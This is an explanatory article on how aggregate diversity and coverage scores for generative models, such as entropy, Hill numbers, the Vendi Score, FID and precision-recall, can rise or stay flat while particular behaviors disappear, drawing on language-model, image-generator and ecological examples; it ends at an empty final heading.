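# When Diversity and Coverage Scores Hide the Loss of Particular Behaviors

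## How a score can rise while a behavior disappears

People who build generative models, which produce text, images, protein structures or other outputs, want those outputs to be varied as well as good. They usually measure variety with an aggregate coverage metric, a single number that summarizes how varied the outputs are or how much of a reference set they cover. Common choices are entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability), recall (the share of the reference data that the outputs cover) and counts of distinct outputs. A model can score better on any of these while it stops producing a particular output that its makers or users wanted, such as a correct solution to a certain problem, a minority viewpoint or an admission of ignorance. Researchers documented this problem in image generators in the late 2010s and, more recently, in language models.

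In *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for a family of text generators, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case by hand. They took 512 real web texts and computed the two scores that researchers usually report for such generators. Generative perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a separate language model, and low values count as good because fluent prose is fairly predictable. Within-text entropy measures how evenly each text spreads its use of tokens (words or pieces of words), and high values count as varied. The real texts had a perplexity of 15.14 and an entropy of 5.443 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Jiang and colleagues then replaced them with 512 copies of a single predictable passage with a rich vocabulary. Perplexity fell to 6.43 and entropy rose to 5.735, so both scores improved even though the set now contained only one distinct text.

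Nobody trained a model to do this, so the case shows only that it is possible with this pair of scores. But the result applies broadly. Jiang and colleagues proved that for any finite collection of texts of equal length, some mixture of at most three of those texts matches both scores exactly. Each text is a point in a plane, with predictability on one axis and entropy on the other. The two scores determine the average of these points, and a weighted mix of at most three well-chosen texts can always match that average. Sampling more text only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

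Scores that compare the generated collection with a real one do better. One of them, MAUVE, fell from 0.960 to 0.004 in a similar test with shorter passages. But it was much less sensitive to a milder loss. It was still 0.934 when the collection held only the quarter of passages easiest for the judging model to predict.

### Models, behaviors and modes

Here we treat a generative model as a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, it assigns each possible response a probability, and sampling means drawing a response at random according to those probabilities. An evaluator rarely sees the whole distribution and usually has only a finite set of samples.

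A behavior is a recognizable kind of output, such as an object class in images, a solved problem, a viewpoint, or an admission of ignorance. A target behavior is one that someone wants the model to keep and has named before measuring. Naming it first matters because, among thousands of behaviors, a few will always decline by chance, and an evaluator who looks for a decline afterward will find one.

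Research on image generators uses two related terms, mode dropping and mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs or data points within a distribution. Mode dropping occurs when a model never or almost never produces a mode that the reference data contain. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes it as a model giving some modes low density. GANs (generative adversarial networks) were the leading image generators of the time. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) reports that a GAN trained on photographs of churches left out many of the people, cars and fences, while the average visual quality of its pictures stayed high. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on few modes. The two often occur together, but a model can also drop one mode while spreading its outputs more evenly over the rest.

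Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, which developers train in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which has learned to predict the next token. A base model continues whatever text it gets and "does not answer you", in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training. Post-training covers the stages that turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model toward outputs that people prefer, usually with a second network standing in for the people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts how today's wider set of post-training methods developed around RLHF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Each of these stages moves probability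 from some outputs to others, so the natural way to look for a lost behavior is to compare the model before and after a stage.

Language models ordinarily give every finite response some positive probability, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a behavior's probability almost never reaches exactly zero. In practice, a behavior is "lost" when it fails to appear in a stated number of samples. If a behavior has probability s on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − s)^n. A behavior with a probability of one in a thousand has a less than 10% chance of appearing in a hundred draws and about a 95% chance of appearing in three thousand. Any report that a behavior has vanished therefore has to state how many samples were drawn.

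### A worked example

Suppose a company's model can respond to a difficult question by answering directly (A), asking for clarification (B) or admitting that it does not know (C). In the company's reference set of good replies, these behaviors make up 90%, 6% and 4%. The company is comparing an old model with a new one and cares most about keeping C. Entropy here is calculated over the behaviors, and coverage is the share of reference replies whose behavior the model produces at all.

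| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) | Coverage | Behaviors produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Old model | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 2 |
| New model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 2 |

Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the behaviors. It is 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.19 bits for the old model and 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits for the new one. Coverage is 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94 for the old model and 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96 for the new one.

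The new model never admits ignorance, yet it looks like an improvement on this dashboard. Its entropy is nearly four times the old model's and closer to the reference, its coverage is two points higher, and the number of behaviors has held steady.

### Three reasons

Entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which behavior each one belongs to. If B and C were swapped in the new model, so that it admitted ignorance 20% of the time and never asked for clarification, its entropy would still be 0.72 bits. Hill numbers, the standard diversity indices in ecology, have the same property. Coverage uses the labels only to look up each behavior's weight. The swap would lower it from 0.96 to 0.94, even though the model would then keep the target behavior.

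For the same reason, a change in entropy is hard to interpret, whether it rises or falls. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that when entropy falls during RLVR, the model may have lost errors, redundant wordings or valuable correct solutions, and the global figure is the same in all three cases. Counting distinct correct answers doesn't solve the problem. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), the count can rise simply because a model is right more often, even as its correct solutions become less diverse.

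The second reason is that coverage weights each behavior by its frequency. Coverage is the sum of the reference frequencies of the behaviors the model produces, so losing a behavior of frequency e lowers coverage by at most e, and by less if the model has gained other behaviors. Losing a behavior that makes up 0.1% of the reference set therefore lowers coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points, no matter how much someone cared about it, and losing ten such behaviors lowers it by at most one point.

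Sampling noise can easily hide drops of that size. If a model's true coverage is 95% and the evaluator knows exactly which behaviors it produces, coverage measured on 1,000 random reference items has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the evaluator scores two such models on separate samples of that size, chance alone will often move the difference by up to 1.9 points either way (the 95% range), which is enough to hide the complete loss of a behavior with a frequency of 1%. With 200 items the range is about 4.3 points either way, enough to hide the loss of C in the example. Using the same reference items for both models removes much of this noise, but a gain can still cancel a loss.

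Some scores make rare losses look even smaller. A kernel discrepancy measures the distance between two collections by comparing the similarities within and between them. Jiang and colleagues show that if a fraction e of a generator's outputs goes wrong, the squared discrepancy is proportional to e², and for a common choice of kernel it is at most 2e². The same algebra holds for a missing mode of frequency e, so with that kernel a missing 1% mode can contribute at most 0.0002 to the squared discrepancy. In the experiments in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026), the tests seldom detected the deletion of half of one mode, which was chosen because removing it shifted the average least. They did detect several other deletions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should declare important subgroups in advance, report how often each one appears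 and record any that are missing.

The last reason is that an aggregate score reports gains minus losses. In the example, coverage gained 0.06 from B and lost 0.04 from C, for a net change of +0.02. Two other measures don't offset losses with gains. Retention is the share of the earlier model's behaviors that the later model still shows, here one out of two. Turnover lists gains and losses separately, here one of each. Neither is hard to compute, but both require a record of which behaviors each model produced, which a single published score doesn't contain.

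### Three grades of evidence

Real studies differ in how much they establish, and the useful way to sort them is by what the score did.

The strongest cases are those where the score rose while the behavior disappeared, because anyone guided by the score would have made the wrong choice. Wu and colleagues give an example from ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with RLVR. On mathematics benchmarks, its average entropy over tokens rose from 0.44 to 0.52, and its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Yet with thousands of attempts per question, it failed on 56 mathematics questions that its starting model had solved, and solved only 5 that the starting model had not. Across all the tasks, which included about 3,400 questions, it lost 163 and gained 36. Some of those losses are surely luck, on questions that either model solves only rarely, but luck alone should produce about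 as many gains as losses. The trend also depends on which entropy is measured. ProRL's entropy over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so an evaluator who tracked it would have seen a decline.

In a smaller experiment, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026, *What pass@k Cannot Measure*) trained a model on its own shortest correct solutions to grade-school math problems. Entropy over tokens, entropy over answers and the number of unique answers per problem rose in all three runs. But on 100 hard competition problems, the trained model scored 3 to 3.5 points lower than the starting model when given one, two or four attempts. This is weaker evidence than ProRL's because the diversity scores and the losses come from different problem sets, the model got worse at hard problems without becoming unable to solve them, and some of the extra variety was wrong answers.

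The pattern also appears outside language. *Proteina* (2025) compares a new generator of protein structures with an earlier system, FrameFlow. One version of the new model beat FrameFlow on the share of usable designs (91.4% against 88.6%) and on both standard diversity scores. But beta sheets, one of the two main structural elements of proteins, made up only 7.2% of its structures, against 18.4% for FrameFlow. The model still produced some beta sheets, and the comparison is between two different systems, not one model before and after a change. The paper also introduces a score that, unlike the standard diversity scores, uses structural classes, and FrameFlow did better on it.

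A score can also stay flat while behaviors disappear, in which case it gives no warning. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports results on four other tasks when a small model learned to answer medical questions. On average, 3.56% of the test items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, for a net change of +0.05 points. Wu and colleagues found a smaller example in another reasoning model, AceReason-7B, which solved 12 questions (24.0%) on one benchmark both before and after RLVR. Only 10 of them were the same questions, though two swaps are too few to generalize from.

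In the remaining cases the score fell but didn't show which behaviors had been lost. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 models of the Olmo 3 family across 15 tasks and uses four diversity metrics to locate the training stages at which variety declines. This warns developers and helps them decide where to look, but an average can decline even if nothing anybody wanted has been lost. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) shows how much more an itemized comparison can reveal. After post-training, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 11.6 points lower on a multilingual test. Pairing the 121,305 items split that figure into 14.5% lost and 2.9% gained. The losses ranged from 8.0% in the languages with the most resources to 25.4% in those with the fewest.

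### What makes a behavior a target

A lost behavior matters only if someone wanted it. If C in the worked example stands for insults, the new model is better in every respect, even though the probabilities and scores in the example are unchanged. Much of post-training is meant to remove certain behaviors. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe this narrowing as the intended effect, but add that the same pressure can push out legitimate alternatives. No score computed from the outputs can distinguish intended losses from the loss of legitimate alternatives, so someone has to decide which behaviors should be kept and state that decision.

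The decision can even differ from one request to the next, depending on whether the user wants variety or historical accuracy. In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini app's generation of pictures of people after the app produced inaccurate historical images. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google gave no measurements, but Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect in another image generator, DALL-E 3, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They asked it for pictures of participants in historical events, with and without an added instruction to vary race. The instruction increased the number of racial groups per picture,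 which already exceeded the historical record, and accuracy about which groups had taken part fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%.

Once someone has named a behavior, they can test for it quite directly. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wanted models to decline math problems that have no answer, so they built a set of such problems and counted refusals. Standard reinforcement training cut the refusal rate by more than 80% in some cases. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored most of the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

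## Diversity indices and the identity of what they count

Ecologists faced this problem long before anyone measured the variety of a language model. A survey of a forest plot yields a count of individuals for each species, and ecologists wanted to reduce these counts to numbers they could compare between places and years. The simplest is richness, the number of species present. But richness gives a species with one surviving individual as much weight as a species with a million, so ecologists also use indices that account for abundance.

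Write p_i for the share of individuals that belong to species i. Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, is the entropy of the worked example with natural logarithms in place of base 2. Simpson's index, Σ p_i², is the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species, so a high value means low diversity. In 1973 the ecologist M. O. Hill brought richness and both indices into one family, now called the Hill numbers:

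D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum runs over the species present, and D_q is an "effective number" of species. If S species are equally common, D_q equals S for every q, so a value of 5 means the community is as diverse as one with five equally common species.

The order q sets the weight of rare species. At q = 0 every species counts equally and D_0 is richness. At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy, which weights each species by its share. At q = 2 it gives 1/Σ p_i², the inverse of Simpson's index, in which common species dominate. As q grows without limit, only the most common species matters. Suppose ten species each make up 9.9% of a community and an eleventh makes up 1%. If the rare one dies out and the others expand equally to replace it, D_0 falls from 11 to 10, D_1 from 10.34 to 10 and D_2 from 10.19 to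 10.

A low q therefore makes the loss of a rare species more visible, as long as nothing else changes. It doesn't help with the two models from the worked example:

| | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (97% A, 3% C) | 2 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| New model (80% A, 20% B) | 2 | 1.65 | 1.47 |

The new model, which never admits ignorance (C), ties with the old one at q = 0 and scores higher at every q above 0.

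No choice of q gives a Hill number that can be used to track a particular species, because every Hill number, like entropy, stays the same when two species swap abundances. Even the whole curve of D_q over all values of q determines only the list of abundances from largest to smallest, not which species has which abundance.

Diversity indices ignore the identity of species by design. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) lists five axioms that ecologists have proposed for a diversity measure. One of them, permutation symmetry, requires that the order in which species are listed make no difference. An index that gave one species special protection would violate this axiom and so would not qualify as a diversity index. The paper also cites Tom Leinster's proof that the Hill numbers are the only measures that satisfy all five axioms when all species are treated as completely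 dissimilar.

### Steady numbers, changing species

Surveys of natural communities show how much the species in a place can change while their number stays about the same. In *Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss*, Dornelas and colleagues (2014) gathered 100 time series from around the world, covering 35,613 species of mammals, birds, fish, invertebrates and plants. Species richness trended upward in 59 of the series and downward in 41, although the researchers had expected diversity to fall in most of them. Most of the slopes were close to zero, as was the overall trend. The other measures of local diversity they tried showed no consistent decline either.

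They then compared each year's species list with the first year's using Jaccard similarity, the number of species on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Similarity fell in 79 of the 100 series, by an average of 0.01 a year. The paper describes this as a change in 10% of the species per decade. If richness is constant, a fall from 1 to 0.9 means that about 5% of the original species have gone and as many new ones have arrived. Chance alone causes some turnover, but simulations of random local extinction and colonization gave an average slope of only −0.000013.

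The new species often don't do what the old ones did. In one of the paper's examples, a coral reef that seaweeds take over may no longer provide the same fisheries, tourism or coastal protection.

In *Estimating local biodiversity change*, Gonzalez, Cardinale and colleagues (2016) strongly criticized the claim about richness, arguing that the surveys did not represent the planet fairly. By their measure, the survey locations lay 41 standard deviations from a representative sample of marine species richness, with the North Atlantic heavily overrepresented. They also argued that short surveys miss slow losses. When they reanalyzed the data using only the first and last counts in each series, longer surveys showed larger declines, averaging 40% after 50 years. Finally, they objected that a survey that starts just after a disturbance records the recovery as a gain and misses the earlier loss.

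Vellend, Dornelas and colleagues (2017), in *Estimates of local biodiversity change over time stand up to scrutiny*, replied that the link between duration and decline in these data depended on a single count of 43 species in 1911, in a survey that recorded fewer than 20 for the next 90 years. Without that count, the link was no longer statistically significant. They also found two errors in the simulations that the critics had used to argue that short surveys give biased results. These findings answer the argument about duration fairly well. Vellend and colleagues conceded the geographic bias but saw no sign that it was hiding a decline. They also acknowledged that nobody yet knows how often species had been lost or gained before the surveys began.

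The two sides disagree much less about composition. The critics, Cardinale, Gonzalez and colleagues, accept in their summary of the debate, *Is local biodiversity declining or not?* (2018), that the time series confirm extensive turnover. The geographic bias still limits how far that finding generalizes, but other records support it. *Archived natural DNA samplers reveal four decades of biodiversity change* (2025) found no universal trend in local diversity, but in every community studied, many taxa disappeared locally while others moved in, and composition changed faster than chance would predict.

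### Measuring turnover

In the worked example, the old model produces A and C, and the new one produces A and B. They share one of the three behaviors, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. Any value below 1 means that the set of behaviors has changed, which an evaluator could not see from the tie at q = 0.

Jaccard similarity treats gains and losses alike, though. If the new model had kept A and C and added B, its similarity to the old one would be 2/3, even though it had lost nothing. Ecologists can separate the two situations with a method by Andrés Baselga, which *What Determines the Probability of Discovering a Species?* applies to surveys of mosses and their relatives in a Chinese nature reserve. The method splits Jaccard dissimilarity (1 minus the similarity) into a part due to replacement and a part due to a difference in richness. The dissimilarity is entirely due to replacement in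 the worked example, and entirely due to a difference in richness in the variant where the model only adds B.

Jaccard similarity also ignores abundance, so it doesn't reflect a behavior's decline until the behavior disappears from the sample. *Plant diversity dynamics over space and time in a warming Arctic* (2025) therefore also uses the Bray–Curtis index, which accounts for changes in abundance. But rare items again have little influence on the result. Bray–Curtis dissimilarity between the old and new models is half the sum of the changes in share, or (0.17 + 0.20 + 0.03)/2 = 0.20. The complete loss of C contributes only 0.015 of that.

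None of these indices identifies which species have been lost. Ecologists have to track individual species to learn that, so the Arctic study also identifies the species lost from each plot. *Linking species local trends from assemblage monitoring to global extinction risk* (2026) tracks 66,209 local populations of 2,362 species to see whether their trends match the species' official extinction-risk categories. Such work needs a lot of data. The study drew on BioTIME, the largest database of its kind, but only 42 of its 386 studies met the requirements, which included at least 20 years of sampling.

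Following species separately helps only if nobody averages the results together again. The Living Planet Index, which combines trends in vertebrate populations, reports an average decline of 69% since 1970. In *Looking back on biodiversity change*, Dornelas, Chase and colleagues (2023) describe another analysis of the same database, in which 18% of populations increased, 15% declined and 67% showed no net change. Much of the difference arises because the index uses a geometric mean, which extreme changes strongly affect. They also point out that an overall decline of 50% could mean that every region lost half or that half the regions lost everything. This point is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the position they say they share in the debate over richness. Cardinale and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers track native and non-native species separately, because the two matter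 differently for conservation.

### The Vendi Score

Computing a Hill number requires first sorting individuals into species. The outputs of a generative model usually come unsorted, and two of them can be partly alike. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapted the Hill number of order 1 to such outputs, and researchers have since applied the score to molecules, images and text, including the output of the Olmo 3 language models.

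The calculation starts with a similarity function, chosen by the evaluator, that gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. For n outputs, the evaluator enters the similarity of every pair in an n × n matrix and divides each entry by n. The next step is to find the eigenvalues of this matrix, n numbers that describe how the outputs spread over independent directions. A large group of similar outputs produces one large eigenvalue, while a lone unusual output produces a small one. For the similarity functions that the method allows, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

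VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

It ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar.

Suppose the old model gives 100 replies, 97 of type A and 3 of type C, and that replies of the same type are identical while replies of different types have nothing in common. The matrix then has eigenvalues of 0.97 and 0.03 and 98 zeros, and the score is 1.14, the same as D_1. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares whenever groups are completely dissimilar and their members identical.

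Friedman and Dieng tested the Vendi Score on two GANs trained on Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible classes. Both GANs produced all 1,000, so their class counts were identical. The Vendi Score was 867 for one and 747 for the other, against 944 for the real images. Uneven class frequencies explain only part of the gap, since the effective number of classes, which accounts for those frequencies, was 949 for the first GAN and 921 for the second. The Vendi Score thus reflected a loss of variety that the class count did not, but it doesn't show which combinations of digits became scarce or less varied.

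Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to other orders by replacing the p_i in the Hill formula with the eigenvalues. They wanted more control over the weight of rare items, which the original score can overlook. In one of their illustrations, a collection had four classes, one of them very rare. The original score was about 3, while scores of orders below 1 were closer to 4.

A low order isn't always better at detecting rare classes. Pasarkar and Dieng tested this with simulations of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that can fold into several shapes. They removed the left-handed state, which made up about 1% of the samples, and compared the scores before and after, using 20,000 molecules for each. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed significantly, but those of very low and very high order hardly changed. Very high orders respond only to the largest groups. Pasarkar and Dieng suggest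 that very low orders detect a rare class only when the variation within the other classes is small. The best order thus depends on the data and on the similarity function. The test also made the loss easier to detect, because no new state appeared when the left-handed one vanished. If an equally rare and equally distinct state had replaced it, the scores would not have changed at any order.

When the index accounts for similarity, losing an unusual behavior lowers the score more than losing one that resembles the rest, a distinction the Hill numbers don't make. Suppose that in the worked example a request for clarification (B) has a similarity of 0.5 to a direct answer (A), while an admission of ignorance (C) resembles neither. The new model's score then drops from 1.65 to 1.50, whereas a model that split its replies 80–20 between A and C would still score 1.65. Yet the new model still scores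 well above the old one's 1.14, and would fall below it only if the similarity between A and B exceeded about 0.90. This holds even though the similarity function already favors C as much as it can, by treating it as completely unlike A and B.

Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, object to how the Vendi Score handles repetition. They argue that adding an output to a collection should never lower its diversity and that adding an exact duplicate should leave it unchanged. The Vendi Score violates both conditions because more copies of a common reply make the collection less even, which lowers the score. Their alternative, magnitude, estimates the effective number of distinct points at many scales of distance. Magnitude does not penalize repetition, but it depends only on the distances between outputs, so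 two collections with the same distances and entirely different contents receive the same value.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places the Vendi Score in a family of measures, most of which can be interpreted as an effective number of distinct elements or modes. The Vendi Score needs no reference data, so it is easy to apply where none exists. It also means, as Friedman and Dieng warn, that random noise can score high, and that the calculation does not take into account what the model was supposed to produce.

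## Scoring image generators: from single numbers to recall and coverage, 2016–2026

People who build image generators usually have the training photographs as reference data. Between 2016 and 2020, they moved from a score that ignored those photographs to scores that estimate how much of the collection a generator could reproduce.

The Inception Score, which dates from 2016, is the one that ignores them. It relies on Inception, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of a labeled collection called ImageNet. For a generated image x, the network gives each class y a probability p(y|x). The average of these probabilities over all generated images is p(y). The score is

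IS = exp(E_x[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

where E_x is the average over generated images and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction for one image departs from the average prediction. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y|x), the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The score is therefore high when the network is sure what each image shows and the images spread evenly over the classes. It runs from 1 to 1,000.

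Variety within a class has no effect on the Inception Score. A generator that had memorized one clear picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and produced them in turn would have H(y) = ln 1,000 and H(y|x) = 0, which gives the maximum score of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a generator that produced one clear picture for each of 100 classes in turn, and nothing for the other 900, would score 100. Both would score higher than real photographs: Barratt and Sharma scored 50,000 from ImageNet and got 63 to 66, depending on the version of the network.

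Barratt and Sharma came close to the maximum in practice. They repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a GAN's images to make the network more confident of a chosen class, working through the classes in turn. The resulting images scored 900, when the best published scores were around 10, but looked no more natural than the originals.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the standard score, does use the reference images. It takes the network's internal features, a long list of numbers describing each image, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

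FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares how the features spread and vary together (Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). A lower score is better, and zero means the two collections have the same mean and covariance.

Dropping a class usually makes FID worse, but so do other faults. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) took five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as a reference and compared it with sets containing the first one, two, three and so on up to all ten classes. The Inception Score generally rose with every added class, including those outside the reference. FID correctly improved up to five classes and then got worse, but it was similar for the set with one class missing and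 the set with one class too many. The paper also shows two GANs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that both had an FID of 49. One produced clear digits but left some of them out, and the other produced all ten badly.

FID can be exactly zero even when a generator misses modes. Suppose a dataset has six equally common classes whose features lie at the corners of a regular hexagon, one class per corner. A generator that produces only every other corner, in equal amounts, has lost half the classes. The hexagon's corners and the remaining triangle's corners have the same mean and covariance, so the FID is 0. An exact match is unlikely with real features, which have far more dimensions, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

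### Counting modes and looking for duplicates

A more direct approach is to count the modes, which requires data whose modes are known. Friedman and Dieng tested the Vendi Score on one such dataset, Stacked MNIST, in which each image contains three digits. A classifier reads the digits in each generated image, and the researcher counts how many of the 1,000 possible combinations appear. The count depends on the sample size. Even a perfect generator will miss about seven combinations in 5,000 images, on average, though it will rarely miss any in 10,000.

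The count can't distinguish between generators that produce every combination, as both of Friedman and Dieng's did. It also ignores variety within a class. Sajjadi and colleagues found two GANs that had collapsed to drawing only the digit 1. One drew only upright strokes and the other also drew tilted ones, but a class count gives both one out of ten. Still, a researcher has to list the combinations that appeared in order to count them, and keeping that list shows exactly which ones are missing.

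Most collections don't come with a complete list of modes. Nobody can enumerate the kinds of human faces. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, got around this by looking for repetition. In a room of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, and in general duplicates become likely once the sample size reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Their test therefore runs as follows:

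1. Generate s images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any of them are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples. If about half the samples of size s contain a duplicate, estimate that the generator can produce about s² distinct images.

On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, 400 images from a widely used GAN were enough to find duplicates. This implies about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contained. Another design needed 1,000 images, which implies about a million faces. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the GANs had not simply memorized their data, but they produced too few distinct faces.

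The estimate can be badly wrong when a generator produces one image far more often than the others. If one image comes up 10% of the time, 20 samples will probably contain a duplicate, however many other images the generator can make. Arora and Zhang reply, fairly, that producing one image so often would itself be a failure. But a low estimate still doesn't show whether the generator can make only a few images or makes one too often.

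Their results on CIFAR-10 are more informative because they tested each class separately. The best generator of the time needed 500 images to produce a duplicate among airplanes, birds, deer or ships, but only 50 among automobiles or frogs. The rule then gives about 250,000 distinct airplanes but only 2,500 distinct automobiles, fewer than the 6,000 in CIFAR-10. If the ten classes had been mixed in equal parts, the same rule would have given a single estimate of about 95,000. The duplicates would still have shown which pictures the generator repeats, but not which ones it never makes.

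### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues addressed the ambiguity of FID by splitting the comparison into precision and recall. Precision is, roughly, the share of generated images that could have come from the real data, and recall is the share of the real data that the generator could produce. A GAN that draws clear digits but leaves some out has high precision and low recall, while one that draws all ten digits badly has low precision and high recall.

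It is less obvious how to treat a class that both collections contain in different amounts. If it makes up 6% of the real images and 20% of the generated ones, the generator may be producing too much of this class or too little of everything else. Sajjadi and colleagues don't choose between these descriptions. They compute a curve that shows the possible trade-offs:

1. Convert all images to Inception features.
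2. Pool the real and generated images and sort them into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. For each cluster c, compute the share of the real images in it, P(c), and the share of the generated images, Q(c).
4. For many positive values of λ, compute precision as Σ min(λP(c), Q(c)) and recall as Σ min(P(c), Q(c)/λ), and plot the pairs.
5. Repeat from the second step several times and average the curves, because k-means starts from random positions.

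The three behaviors of the worked example can serve as the clusters. At λ = 1, precision and recall are equal, and both measure the overlap between the model's distribution and the reference. This overlap is 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.93 for the old model and 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86 for the new one. As λ approaches zero, recall rises to its maximum, which is 0.94 for the old model and 0.96 for the new one, matching the coverage column in the table. The old model is ahead at λ = 1 and behind near zero, so an evaluator who looked at the whole curve would at least see that the new model was not simply better. But the new model's overlap would still be 0.86 if it had kept every admission of ignorance and given correspondingly fewer direct answers.

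Twenty clusters are also too few to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so a class can disappear while images from other classes still fill its cluster.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found the curve unreliable for another reason. Users often apply truncation, a setting that trades variety for quality by restricting a generator to its more typical outputs. When the researchers gradually removed truncation from StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, recall should have risen and precision fallen, but the clustering method showed both rising. They suspect that truncation packs so many generated images into a small region that they form separate clusters containing no real images.

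Their replacement dispenses with clusters. To compute recall:

1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and convert them to features with a classifier network.
2. For each generated image, find the distance to its third-nearest neighbor among the other generated images, and draw a ball of that radius around it.
3. Report the share of real images that lie inside at least one ball.

Precision is the same calculation with real and generated images swapped. The balls are meant to fill the gaps between samples, so that together they approximate the region the generator can reach. With this method, the truncation test gave the expected result.

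The new recall also detected losses that FID had missed. BigGAN, one of the best generators of ImageNet classes at the time, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, even though its FID for both was quite good. Real pictures of lemons vary little, so a generator can miss much of that variation while its images stay close to the real ones in feature space.

### How one bad image raises recall

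This method's weakness is that an outlying image gets a huge ball, because its nearest neighbors are far away. Every real image inside that ball then counts as covered.

Suppose that features are positions on a line and that ten real images lie at 0, 1, 2, ..., 9. A generator produces four images at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For simplicity, let the ball around each generated image reach only to its nearest generated neighbor. The four balls together cover −0.1 to 0.4 and contain one real image, so recall is 10%. Now suppose the generator also produces a badly distorted image at 20. Its nearest neighbor is at 0.3, so its ball has a radius of 19.7 and contains the real images from 1 to 9. Recall rises to 100%, although the generator still makes nothing that resembles nine of the ten real images.

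*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme case of a generator that produces only the two training photographs that lie farthest apart. The ball around each one reaches the other, and since no two training photographs are farther apart, both balls contain the entire training set. Precision is 1 because both images are real, and recall is 1 on the training photographs and very probably close to 1 on new ones.

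The effect also appears with ordinary generators. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) divided StyleGAN's pictures into typical ones and outliers, in a ratio of ten to one. The outliers had more distortions and odd combinations. As they added the outliers to the typical pictures, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms. Some of that gain may be real variety, but the added pictures were mostly the generator's worst. *Rarity Score* (2022), which proposes a measure of how unusual an individual image is, gives the same warning about isolated samples.

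Balls also grow when samples become sparse. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of scores for generated medical scans, tested recall on 500 real scans from 500 people by removing more and more modes and recomputing recall each time. Recall should fall as modes disappear, but it rose at all 12 stages of the feature network that were tested, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. Each removal left fewer scans, which lay farther apart and therefore got bigger balls. Part of the rise comes from the shrinking sample, and an evaluator who always generates the same number of images would avoid that part.

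### Density and coverage

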